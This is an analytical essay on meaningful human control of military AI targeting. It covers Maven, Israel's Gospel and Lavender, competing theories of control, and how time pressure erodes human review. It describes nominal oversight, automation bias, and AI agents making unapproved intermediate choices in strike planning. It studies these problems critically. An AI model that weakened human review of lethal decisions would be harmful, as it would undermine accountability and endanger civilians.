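# Meaningful human control of military AI under time pressure and at scale

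## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should actually decide on the use of force, not just formally approve it. The phrase grew out of the debate over weapons that attack without further human action, and states, armed forces and scholars still dispute what it requires. Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) that armed forces now use in attacks sorts surveillance footage, picks out vehicles and buildings, proposes targets and ranks ways to attack them. A person then approves the strike, and the AI does not fire the weapon. Even if a person approves every strike, that may not be enough for meaningful human control.

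A person can approve a strike without having meaningful control over it, because the approval comes late. By then, other people and several pieces of software have settled where to look, what an object probably is, whether civilians are nearby and which weapon is suitable. Someone who relies on that work to approve a strike in a few seconds has made a decision, but may have had no grounds for making a different one.

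The targeting process, which soldiers call the kill chain, runs from gathering information to assessing the result. The most detailed public description of the American version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon revised this doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but only the 2018 edition is public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV.

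### One target, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an enemy brigade keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The warehouse shares a wall with a car repair shop and is across the road from an apartment block.

Before anyone has noticed the warehouse, the commander sets objectives and priorities, here to cut the brigade's supply of rockets, and decides who may approve what. Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts then gather far more than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command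 from 2016 to 2019, recalled leaving a lot of information "on the floor" because there were too few analysts. AI now goes through such material first, so the analyst sees the fraction it has flagged, and possibly nobody looks at the rest.

Identification comes next. Computer-vision models, trained on example images to recognise objects, find trucks at the loading bay and mark each with a yellow box on the analyst's screen. Other software can translate and summarise intercepted radio traffic. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, from the company Primer, and warns that a system poorly trained in a local dialect could flag a harmless expression as suspect. The analyst can correct or reject a label. But the boxes mark only trucks, so the claim that the building holds rockets is an inference. It may rest on the boxes, on the summary of an intercepted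 call, or on somebody's guess about why the trucks come at night.

Someone then nominates the warehouse, which means proposing it as a possible target. In the American process, staff open an electronic folder on the building to collect intelligence, planning and legal information. Software can also nominate targets. Wood and colleagues give two Israeli examples. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender scores individual people by signs such as phone patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. When software nominates a target, the person sees an entry in a list, perhaps with a score beside it. An American commander can ask the intelligence agencies for a second opinion on a doubtful target, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against asking for one on every target because that would strain the agencies' capacity.

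A board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. Three legal duties matter most here. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, so the warehouse is a lawful target only if the rockets are there. Even then, proportionality requires the attacker to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack means taking constant care to spare civilians, doing everything feasible to verify the target, and choosing weapons and methods that reduce the harm, such as striking at night when the repair shop is empty.

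These duties require qualitative judgments that depend on circumstances, a point central to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) add that states and commanders remain responsible for these duties whatever technology they use. They also observe that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and they doubt that doing so is technically possible. Software can still supply much of the information that lawyers and planners use, including estimates of civilian harm. Staff check the building against a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and trained specialists estimate the likely casualties. American doctrine does not allow that estimate alone to decide the matter, and the most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense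 or the President. The person at this step must therefore use a map, the no-strike list and the casualty estimate to weigh the harm to people in the apartment block against the value of destroying a store of rockets.

Planners then match a weapon to the building, set the exact point of impact, and use models of weapon effects to predict the damage. AI can propose and rank the available aircraft or launchers. CSIS reports that users in the Pentagon's public demonstrations compare these options by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Planners need this information, but it doesn't cover the repair shop.

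The warehouse is now on a ranked list that the commander can approve, reject or amend. Staff normally brief the commander on a summary of the plan, so even without AI the commander never sees most of the evidence. Approval can involve much less review than that. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, describes trials in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A representative of Palantir, the software company behind the system, gave another example in which the software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

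A bomb that flies to fixed coordinates needs little AI for the strike itself, but a drone chasing a moving target may need more. Some drones have what manufacturers call "last mile" autonomy, meaning that the operator directs the attack and onboard software completes it if jamming cuts the connection. The operator may then not see the final seconds.

Afterwards, analysts confirm where the weapon landed, estimate the damage and may recommend another strike. A fuller assessment also covers harm to civilians. Software can display the surveillance feeds on the same screen that showed the target. From above, it is much easier to see that a roof has collapsed than to see who was in the repair shop. An error that the assessment misses can carry over into the next round of targeting.

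The warehouse is a planned target because staff knew of it, researched it in advance and scheduled the attack. Suppose instead that a truck with a loaded launcher drives out of the gate. The Joint Chiefs call this a target of opportunity, and staff usually deal with it within the current 24-hour period of operations. They find the truck, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, attack, and assess the result. The decision still includes a legal check and an estimate of civilian harm, under the same general standards as for the warehouse, but staff may know less about the truck when they fire. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can also complete nearly the whole sequence with much less coordination. Software that finds and ranks targets is probably most useful here, where people have the least time to question it.

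### The Maven Smart System

American forces now do much of this work in one program, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and which began by labelling drone imagery. The system combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. A user can select a detected object, compare suggested ways of striking it, order the strike and watch the effect without moving data by hand among eight or nine systems, as staff once did. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than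 2,000 staff. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), after a campaign against Iran in which American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) describes plans for a standard eight-hour operator course. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (Newsmax, 2026, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*).

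### Decision support, autonomous weapons and AI agents

Maven is a decision-support system, software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. American policy has followed this distinction, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 restricts autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a big change.

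Wood and colleagues give reason to doubt that autonomous weapons always leave people with less control than decision support does. A missile that homes in on enemy radars selects the final target itself, but people have already decided what kind of object it may attack and within what limits, and the main worry is whether it works reliably. When a system recommends targets, a person formally makes the choice but can still leave the hard part, deciding who might live or die, to the system.

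AI agents make the line harder to draw. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools and acts toward a goal. An agent asked to find options for striking the warehouse could read the target folder, check which aircraft are free and draft a plan, making small choices along the way that nobody approves individually. Maven already offers users interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools. In 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents for commanders and promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

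Human agency is the capacity of people to make choices and act on them. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) prefers this term to "control", which suggests a person directing a tool. Bode argues that in practice people and machines share some of the thinking, and either can have the larger share. An analyst who looks only where the yellow boxes are has given up some room for choice long before a commander approves a strike.

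### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. A person is in the loop when the system cannot attack until that person authorises it, either by considering a specific target or choosing from a list. A person is on the loop when the system can detect and attack targets by itself while the person supervises and may have a limited time to veto. A person is out of the loop when the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight.

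These labels describe only the end of the process and leave out all the earlier steps, such as preparing the data. They also leave out how long the person has to decide, what evidence is on the screen, how many other targets are waiting and whether the person could find out that the machine is wrong. Two officers could both be in the loop for the warehouse, even if one spends an afternoon with the folder, asks the analyst about the trucks and sends a drone back for another look, while the other taps "approve" on a tablet for the fortieth time that shift. Bode warns that a human in the loop may turn out to be a reassuring presence with no real effect on the decision.

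American doctrine may be moving toward the supervisory role. According to NDTV, the April 2026 revision describes humans initiating actions in current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That description would fit both officers at the warehouse.

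## What makes human control meaningful

Under many theories of meaningful human control, a person who only watches an automatic weapon can have more control than a person who approves each target, even though the labels "on the loop" and "in the loop" suggest the opposite.

The American Phalanx, which dates from the late 1970s, is an automatic gun that defends warships against missiles. Navies turned to such weapons because they doubted that sailors could react fast enough to low-flying missiles, as Bode (2025) explains in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* that automatic modes also help when several missiles arrive together. If a captain on the open sea expects an attack and switches such a gun to automatic, it will fire at anything small, fast and heading for the ship. An officer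 supervises the gun and can switch it off, but has only seconds to do so.

The other example is a clerk, a trained intelligence officer doing clerical work, who approves targets from a list produced by software. The clerk sees a name, a score and an address on a screen, and taps "approve" or "reject" about 20 seconds later. The clerk may reject any name, and no strike happens without the clerk's approval. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous Israeli source's account of checking Lavender's targets in Gaza, which Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) discuss in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*.

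### Article 36 and the fire button

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group concerned with the harm weapons do. In March 2013 the British government promised parliament that people would always control its weapons. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described a drone that fires based on data from its own sensors, and had called this legal if the system could properly apply the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out the conflict and urged the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

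The group listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for diplomats, contained Article 36's best-known example, a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that people broadly reject machines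 that apply force without any human control, and the second is that a person who presses the button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not supply that control. Amoroso and colleagues frame the concern as meaningful versus perfunctory control.

The clerk's role is very similar to that of the person at the fire button. Each tap is a positive action, so the clerk fully meets that requirement. But the clerk can't tell from a name, a score and an address why the software picked this man or who else lives with him.

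The gun is harder to judge. Article 36 reported the usual argument for ship-mounted anti-missile systems, that the operator understands what the sensors react to and controls where and for how long the systems operate. The November memo discusses a similar case, an artillery shell that searches a chosen area and strikes the first object with the heat signature of a combat vehicle. A tractor or a school bus could also match that signature. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there and to weigh the risk.

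That reasoning could also cover the gun. But Article 36 did not settle whether switching the gun on starts an attack or whether each burst of fire is a separate attack. It accepted that one attack may include several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought.

### Starting from weapons already in use

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, began with the weapons that armed forces already had. In an article for Just Security, a law and policy website, they argued that a definition which rules out weapons "used without controversy for decades" must have missed what is new about autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, arrived at three components:

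- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made sure that people can control the weapon effectively, and the operators have proper training.

By this definition, the captain has meaningful control of the gun. The captain consciously decides to switch it on and, on the open sea, knows roughly what could come into range. The clerk also decides consciously but is hardly informed, and cannot establish in 20 seconds, from a name and a score, that a strike is lawful. Good design and training would not fix this, because the clerk would still lack the necessary information.

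Bode's study of air defence gives reason to doubt that existing practice is a sound starting point for a definition. By one estimate, 89 states operate air defence systems. As these systems became more automatic, operators turned from active controllers into passive supervisors, with little to do until they had to act very quickly. Bode finds that such problems contributed to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In Bode's view, decades of using these weapons have taught states to accept a reduced form of control as normal, although nobody openly decided that they should. If so, a definition based on existing practice will adopt the same low standard. This seems a stronger objection to basing the definition on practice than to the verdict on the gun, since a short-range weapon on an empty sea is a much easier case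 than a missile battery under an airline route.

Roff and Moyes put more weight on what happens after someone switches the weapon on. Their list includes "a potential for timely intervention" as well as reliable and transparent technology, accurate information and accountability. The officer beside the gun has an off switch, but it is doubtful that a few seconds give them a real chance to intervene.

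### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wrote that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant, and they offered one. Their theory builds on an older idea from the philosophy of free will, that people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. The philosopher Nathan Wood describes and criticises the theory in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026).

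The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who properly understands their moral significance and can answer for them. Having a person press a button at the end of the process is not enough to satisfy these conditions.

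Suppose the man on the clerk's list sold his phone last week and the software is scoring the new owner's calls. Everyone involved would want to know this before a strike. But the sale doesn't change the score, and nothing on the screen would alert the clerk, so the software and the clerk together fail to track a reason that matters. Tracing also fails, because none of the people who contributed to the strike understands it. The developers understand the scoring but have never heard of this man, the commander asked for targets of a certain kind, and the clerk knows only what is on the screen.

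The gun's behaviour traces back to the captain, who knows what it does and chose to turn it on. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to morally important features of their surroundings. The gun responds to an incoming missile, but it would not hold fire just because a fast object was an aircraft in distress.

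Wood thinks this standard is too strict. A thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its owner has chosen. It will not adjust for a visiting colleague who falls ill in the cold, but the owner still controls it and has merely forgotten the colleague. Wood adds that international law requires people, not weapons, to respond to reasons. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle, even though they are using it criminally.

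The rifle example is convincing partly because the shot immediately follows the decision. A gun in automatic mode keeps operating while the captain's knowledge becomes outdated. One way to keep both insights is to apply the tracking condition to the captain and the gun together. The captain then provides the responsiveness the gun lacks by turning it off when the surroundings change. Control lasts only as long as the captain can notice such changes in time to act.

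### What the person is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive three human roles from the main ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons. First, a person acts as a fail-safe, catching malfunctions and mistakes before they do harm. Second, a person bears responsibility, so that someone can answer for a wrongful attack. Third, a person exercises moral agency, because a decision that may kill someone should be made by a human who can recognise what is at stake.

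These roles are justified for different reasons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that suitably restrained machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do, since machines feel no fear or anger, although he saw "daunting problems" in the way. If they did, a human fail-safe would be less necessary, but someone would still need to bear responsibility, and the case for moral agency would hardly change. Similarly, Article 36 argued in 2013 that proportionality calls for a moral judgment, and that choosing to obey the law has value only if the person was free to choose otherwise.

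Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for all weapons and propose a high level by default. They allow exceptions only where states agree on a particular weapon and use, and people can still perform all three roles. They find Germany's MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome, which defend against objects, less troubling than Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, during which time civilians may come into view. The ship's gun resembles MANTIS, so it is a good candidate for an exception.

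In 2026, Amoroso and Tamburrini, now writing with Diego Mauri, concluded that having a person like the clerk sign off every strike does not guarantee a fail-safe. Someone under extreme time pressure, with too much information and superiors who reward approvals, often cannot check the system or object to its advice.

Their extended concept of meaningful human control adapts a 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had autonomous weapons in mind. People must be able to judge whether such a weapon is limited to lawful targets, and to intervene, which requires limits on the duration, scope and scale of its use. With decision support, the main danger is that software gives people a false picture. The people who decide therefore need four abilities, which look like this in the clerk's case:

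- Assess whether the software's inference is true. The clerk would need to see that the score depends on a phone, and have some way to check who carries it.
- Form a considered judgment of the advice. Even if the man is a fighter, attacking him at this address may be unlawful or pointless.
- Foresee the likely effects of acting on it, such as what the blast would do to the family upstairs.
- Filter the output, which includes rejecting a name or setting it aside until better evidence arrives.

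The clerk has only the last ability, and only nominally. The clerk can tap "reject", but without the other three abilities has no particular reason to reject one name and approve the next.

This is the most useful definition for systems like Maven, because it specifies what a person must be able to do with a recommendation. But it doesn't require people to use those abilities, so someone with full information and enough time could still approve every name without reading the file. It also doesn't clearly require one person to have all four abilities. In the warehouse example, an analyst assesses the trucks, specialists estimate casualties and a commander approves the strike. That division of labour is reasonable only if the commander hears about the analyst's doubts.

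### Purpose before definition

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people who call for meaningful human control usually fail to say what it is for. They should settle this first, because different purposes require different institutions. When the purpose is left unstated, people can agree on the phrase and still disagree about how it applies to examples.

If the purpose of human control is to have someone to hold responsible, a record of the clerk's approvals might partly achieve that. If the purpose is to catch errors, a second analyst who has separate evidence and never sees the score would be better. If it is to respect the dignity of the man on the list, somebody has to give his case real attention, however accurate the software is. A person at the trigger of the ship's gun would probably make the crew less safe, so putting one there would need a purpose other than safety.

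Bode reaches a similar recommendation by studying military practice. Bode thinks control is weak partly because states have not clearly specified what the people involved should accomplish. Possible goals include correcting the system, acting in an emergency, protecting dignity, keeping someone accountable and slowing a decision down. Bode wants states to assign these goals to particular people throughout the life of a system.

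A list of the purposes of human control is not enough to decide what to do when they conflict, and slowing a decision down will often conflict with defending a ship. But the list makes it easier to notice when someone has met only the easiest purpose and claims to have met the rest. For example, a clerk's signature can make it easy to find someone to blame for a strike without making the strike any less likely to be a mistake.

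### Extending or replacing a person's will

Wood offers the strongest defence of the gun. If meaningful control required a person to direct each individual attack as it happens, it would rule out anti-missile defences that few people object to. Wood calls this standard a ban in disguise. Wood also points out that in international law an "attack" can be a larger effort made up of many strikes.

Wood argues that a person can exercise control in advance. For example, a weapon might recognise tanks by their radar profile, sound and vibration but may confuse them with bulldozers. Its user can choose a model with a short range, keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night when bulldozer drivers are at home, and require several sensors to agree before it strikes. Each limit removes possible outcomes. Nobody can call the weapon back once it has left, but what it does still follows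 from decisions that a competent person made. Wood calls this a will-extending system.

With a will-offloading system, by contrast, people hand over the judgment they were supposed to make. Wood's main example is decision support, although good design and training can prevent the problem. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about the target, the bystanders and the limits before releasing it, whereas the clerk receives the machine's answer first, and it influences any thinking that follows. A person who simply defers to that answer becomes one of Wood's "meat-robots pressing buttons". The captain therefore controls the gun, but the clerk has very little control over the strikes despite personally approving each one.

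Wood considers the objection that a senior officer also sets the parameters for a target list, so the list might extend that officer's will just as the gun extends the captain's. Wood replies that the weapon's user must think through a whole engagement in advance, whereas with decision support people get involved only after the machine has produced its output. This is true of the clerk but less clearly of the senior officer, who may have thought hard about what kind of person to target. And a captain who leaves the gun on automatic out of habit has also left a judgment to the machine. The distinction probably applies better to ways of using a system than to types of system.

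It also depends on a thin idea of control. If the tank-hunting weapon destroys a bulldozer, Wood holds that its user was still in control, provided the user knew of the risk and took precautions. Control in this sense is compatible with a bad outcome or even a crime. Bode's research on loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to attack, also raises a practical worry. The longer and farther a weapon flies, the less its user's earlier judgment may fit what it finds. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined have flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

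### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, which compared such command to the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Their own version is based on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. The commander states an intent and sets limits, and the machine acts on its own initiative within them, as a junior officer would.

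The best argument for this is that armies have always had to trust people they could not supervise. An enemy will jam radio links, so a system that needs constant human direction may fail just when the unit needs it. Constant direction also gives up the speed the army bought the machine for. Mission command already has rules about who is responsible, and Hepworth and colleagues would apply them to the whole unit.

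A fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the idea. The commander chooses a concealed route and tells the vehicle to check back before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message cannot get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision while it is on its way.

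Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success. It is one for an ambulance, but it would be alarming for a strike because a commander who disagreed could not undo it. They also concede that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines. Part of their criticism is of a narrow version of control, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene, and Horowitz and Scharre's definition doesn't require that.

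The captain's order to defend the ship against missiles fits the command model well. In the clerk's case, the model shifts attention to the commander. If the commander gave the software a clear intent and firm limits, and someone can verify what it did, the clerk may hardly matter. A supporter could call this more honest than pretending that the clerk decides, but it leaves open who would notice that a particular man on the list is the wrong one.

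### Agency shared between people and machines

All these accounts treat the person and the machine as separate, with one controlling the other. Bode rejects that separation and holds that the two share the thinking, which Bode calls distributed agency. Bode argues that giving a task to a machine also changes the people who remain, as happened to air defence operators, whereas military planners often assume that each side can simply do what it does best.

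At talks in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026) used the term "nominal human control" for cases in which people seem to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. The clerk fits this description, and the officer beside the gun may fit it too. Bode finds the gun less reassuring than Wood or Horowitz and Scharre do.

Bode's approach is good at finding where people lose influence, including far from the final decision. It is less useful to someone who must approve or forbid a system, because it describes a spectrum without marking the point at which control becomes meaningful. Bode considers setting that point a moral choice that policymakers should make openly, and expects the answer to vary with the use and the risk.

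### Where the verdicts differ

The clerk fails on nearly every account. It passes only on the view that control serves just to identify someone to blame, and perhaps on a version of the command model that relies entirely on the officer who set the criteria. The accounts disagree more about the gun. Wood clearly approves of it, but it fails the strict tracking condition. Much of this disagreement is about timing. Wood requires only a sound judgment before the gun is switched on, while Roff and Moyes also want a chance to intervene once it is running.

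Suppose instead the ship sails under a busy airline route with the gun still on automatic. On Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the captain may lose meaningful control, because the captain no longer knows enough to ensure that the next burst is lawful. Wood would more likely conclude that the captain still has control and is using it negligently. Both views give a reason not to leave the gun on, but on Wood's view the blame falls squarely on the captain, while Horowitz and Scharre's also raises questions about whoever sent the ship there without better information.

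With the whole intelligence file, an afternoon for each name and a telephone to call the analysts, the clerk could have the four abilities Amoroso and colleagues describe. Wood could still worry that the machine's recommendation came first, and Bode would want to know how often clerks in that office actually say no. None of these theories specifies how much time would be enough.

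## How time pressure removes deliberation

The clerk's approval would be far more meaningful if each name got an afternoon of review, but a reviewer can't always have that much time. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time scarcity. Inherent time scarcity comes from events, such as the flight time of a missile. Induced time scarcity comes from an armed force's own choice of tempo or volume. The reviewer may feel the same pressure either way, but a commander who wants a hundred targets a day could ask for fewer, whereas nobody can make a missile fly more slowly.

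### Nuclear early warning

Countries with nuclear early-warning systems use satellites and radars to watch for missile attacks. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time, staff have to work out what the sensors have detected, check it and brief a leader. The leader then has to judge whether the attack is real and whether a nuclear response would be necessary and proportionate. The major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make this last decision. They have not ruled out using AI for other steps, including detecting launches, spotting launch preparations and selecting possible responses.

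The argument for AI in launch detection is that software can process sensor data faster, and perhaps with fewer errors, which would leave the leader more time. Whether it does depends on a simple budget:

deliberation time = window − processing time − verification time

Suppose, hypothetically, that a leader must decide within 25 minutes of the first detection. Without AI, staff need 10 minutes to process the data and 5 to verify the result, which leaves 10 for deliberation. AI cuts the processing to 6 minutes, but staff cannot see how it reached its conclusion, so checking the output takes them 11 minutes. The leader now has 8 minutes to deliberate, 2 fewer than without AI.

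The leader instead gains time to deliberate when the AI saves more processing time than it adds in checking. Here the AI saves 4 minutes, so this happens if the check takes less than 9 minutes. A 7-minute check would leave 12 minutes for deliberation. Designers might shorten the check by having the system display the satellite images that triggered an alarm, so that an officer can compare them directly with radar data.

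Amoroso and colleagues doubt that current AI will save time overall, for three reasons. Tests measure how often a system errs on average, but not whether a particular alarm is false. Researchers who deliberately try to fool machine-learning systems have found that the systems make mistakes no person would make. And because the systems are opaque, it takes longer to find out why one raised an alarm.

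The first reason is especially strong because nuclear attacks are rare. A system that assessed the sensor data once an hour and raised a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 assessments would still produce almost one false alarm a year. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm of one has so far been false. A leader would have good reason to doubt an alarm even from this very accurate system, and staff would still have to check it.

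If staff skipped the check, the leader in the illustration would have 19 minutes, nearly twice as many as without AI. But the leader would spend them deciding how to respond to an attack that may not be real. Lawyers have not settled how to treat a state that uses force because it mistakenly, but in good faith, believes it is under attack, and a legal answer after a nuclear strike would come too late to prevent the harm.

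The budget explains how a faster system can leave people with less time to think, but it leaves out some complications. A leader can start discussing the options while staff are still checking, and ten calm minutes are more useful than ten frantic ones.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations of induced scarcity come from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. They concern Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender to find targets in its bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

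+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, but its most famous figure comes from on-the-record comments to the news site Ynet by Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. Kochavi said that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new targeting division with AI tools generated 100 a day during the 11-day operation of 2021. The comparison probably overstates what the software contributed, because it sets a slow period against a war and the division also had hundreds of staff. It is still good evidence that the military wanted and obtained more targets.

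In earlier operations, a shortage of targets limited the pace of strikes. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that after three weeks of fighting in Gaza in 2014, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the Israeli air force had no targets of military value left. In 2023 it struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, by the military's count. When software removes the shortage, the next limit is how fast people can check targets.

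One anonymous source from the targeting division described the work there as a factory. The source said staff followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. If this one person's impression of the incentives is accurate, an analyst who spent an hour finding a good reason to drop a target would have received no credit for it.

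+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) also relies on anonymous sources, in this case six officers. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was right about a person's link to Hamas in about 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

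A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, only to make sure that the target was a man. Listening to a voice was often enough. This check could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. called a common error.

Dozens of 20-second checks take well under an hour in total, so their number alone doesn't explain why each was so short. B. may have had many other duties, and a strike still required an assessment of civilian harm. But B. also said that staff had checked more thoroughly at first and stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time. That kind of trust can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available signs that it is wrong. Another source said that an officer's time was worth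 spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong person. The people who set that priority could have chosen differently.

The implied error rate of about 10% comes from that one internal check, which the public knows about only through the anonymous officers. It also depends on who counts as a member of Hamas, and one source complained that the training data included civil defence workers. The rate may not have stayed at 10% either. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and said that staff lowered the rating needed for a strike on days when there were too few. A lower threshold includes people with weaker evidence against them, so errors would normally become more common as the pressure rose.

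The officers' accounts don't fully agree. Some said general permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, while an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. They may have been describing different units or stages, but readers have no way to check.

### The Israeli military's reply

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects the central claims in a statement last updated in October 2026. It says the claims that the systems select targets autonomously, or that it uses them to strike in violation of international law, are completely false. According to the IDF, Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to look into, and Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence. It says an analyst must independently examine each Gospel suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander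 decides on the strike after an individual assessment of civilian harm. In its reply to the Guardian, which also reported the officers' accounts, the IDF denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

If staff followed these procedures, reviewers would have much of what the clerk lacks. But the statement mostly covers what the rules require, and omits how long reviews take and how often analysts reject a suggestion. It is also hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers said earlier. In November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In a 2023 lecture, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage, an intelligence colonel described a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, but also stressed that people make the final decisions.

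Both sides could be partly right. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) suggests that the IDF describes what the tools were for and how the process should work, while the anonymous officers describe what happened under pressure after 7 October. As support, Elliott cites the Israeli air force's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. That figure shows that the strikes were rushed, but not necessarily that the reviews were, since staff had probably studied some of the sites before the war. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran maintains that lawyers and commanders do sometimes reject targets that the software proposes.

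Outsiders cannot currently settle the matter. Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza* (2024), acknowledged that it could not document when and where the military was using these tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully test the reports without access to the systems. The claim that the military greatly accelerated target production has solid support, including from its own former chief, but the 20-second and 10% figures and the reports of pressure on staff depend on anonymous sources whom the public cannot question.

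### Can an attacker plead haste?

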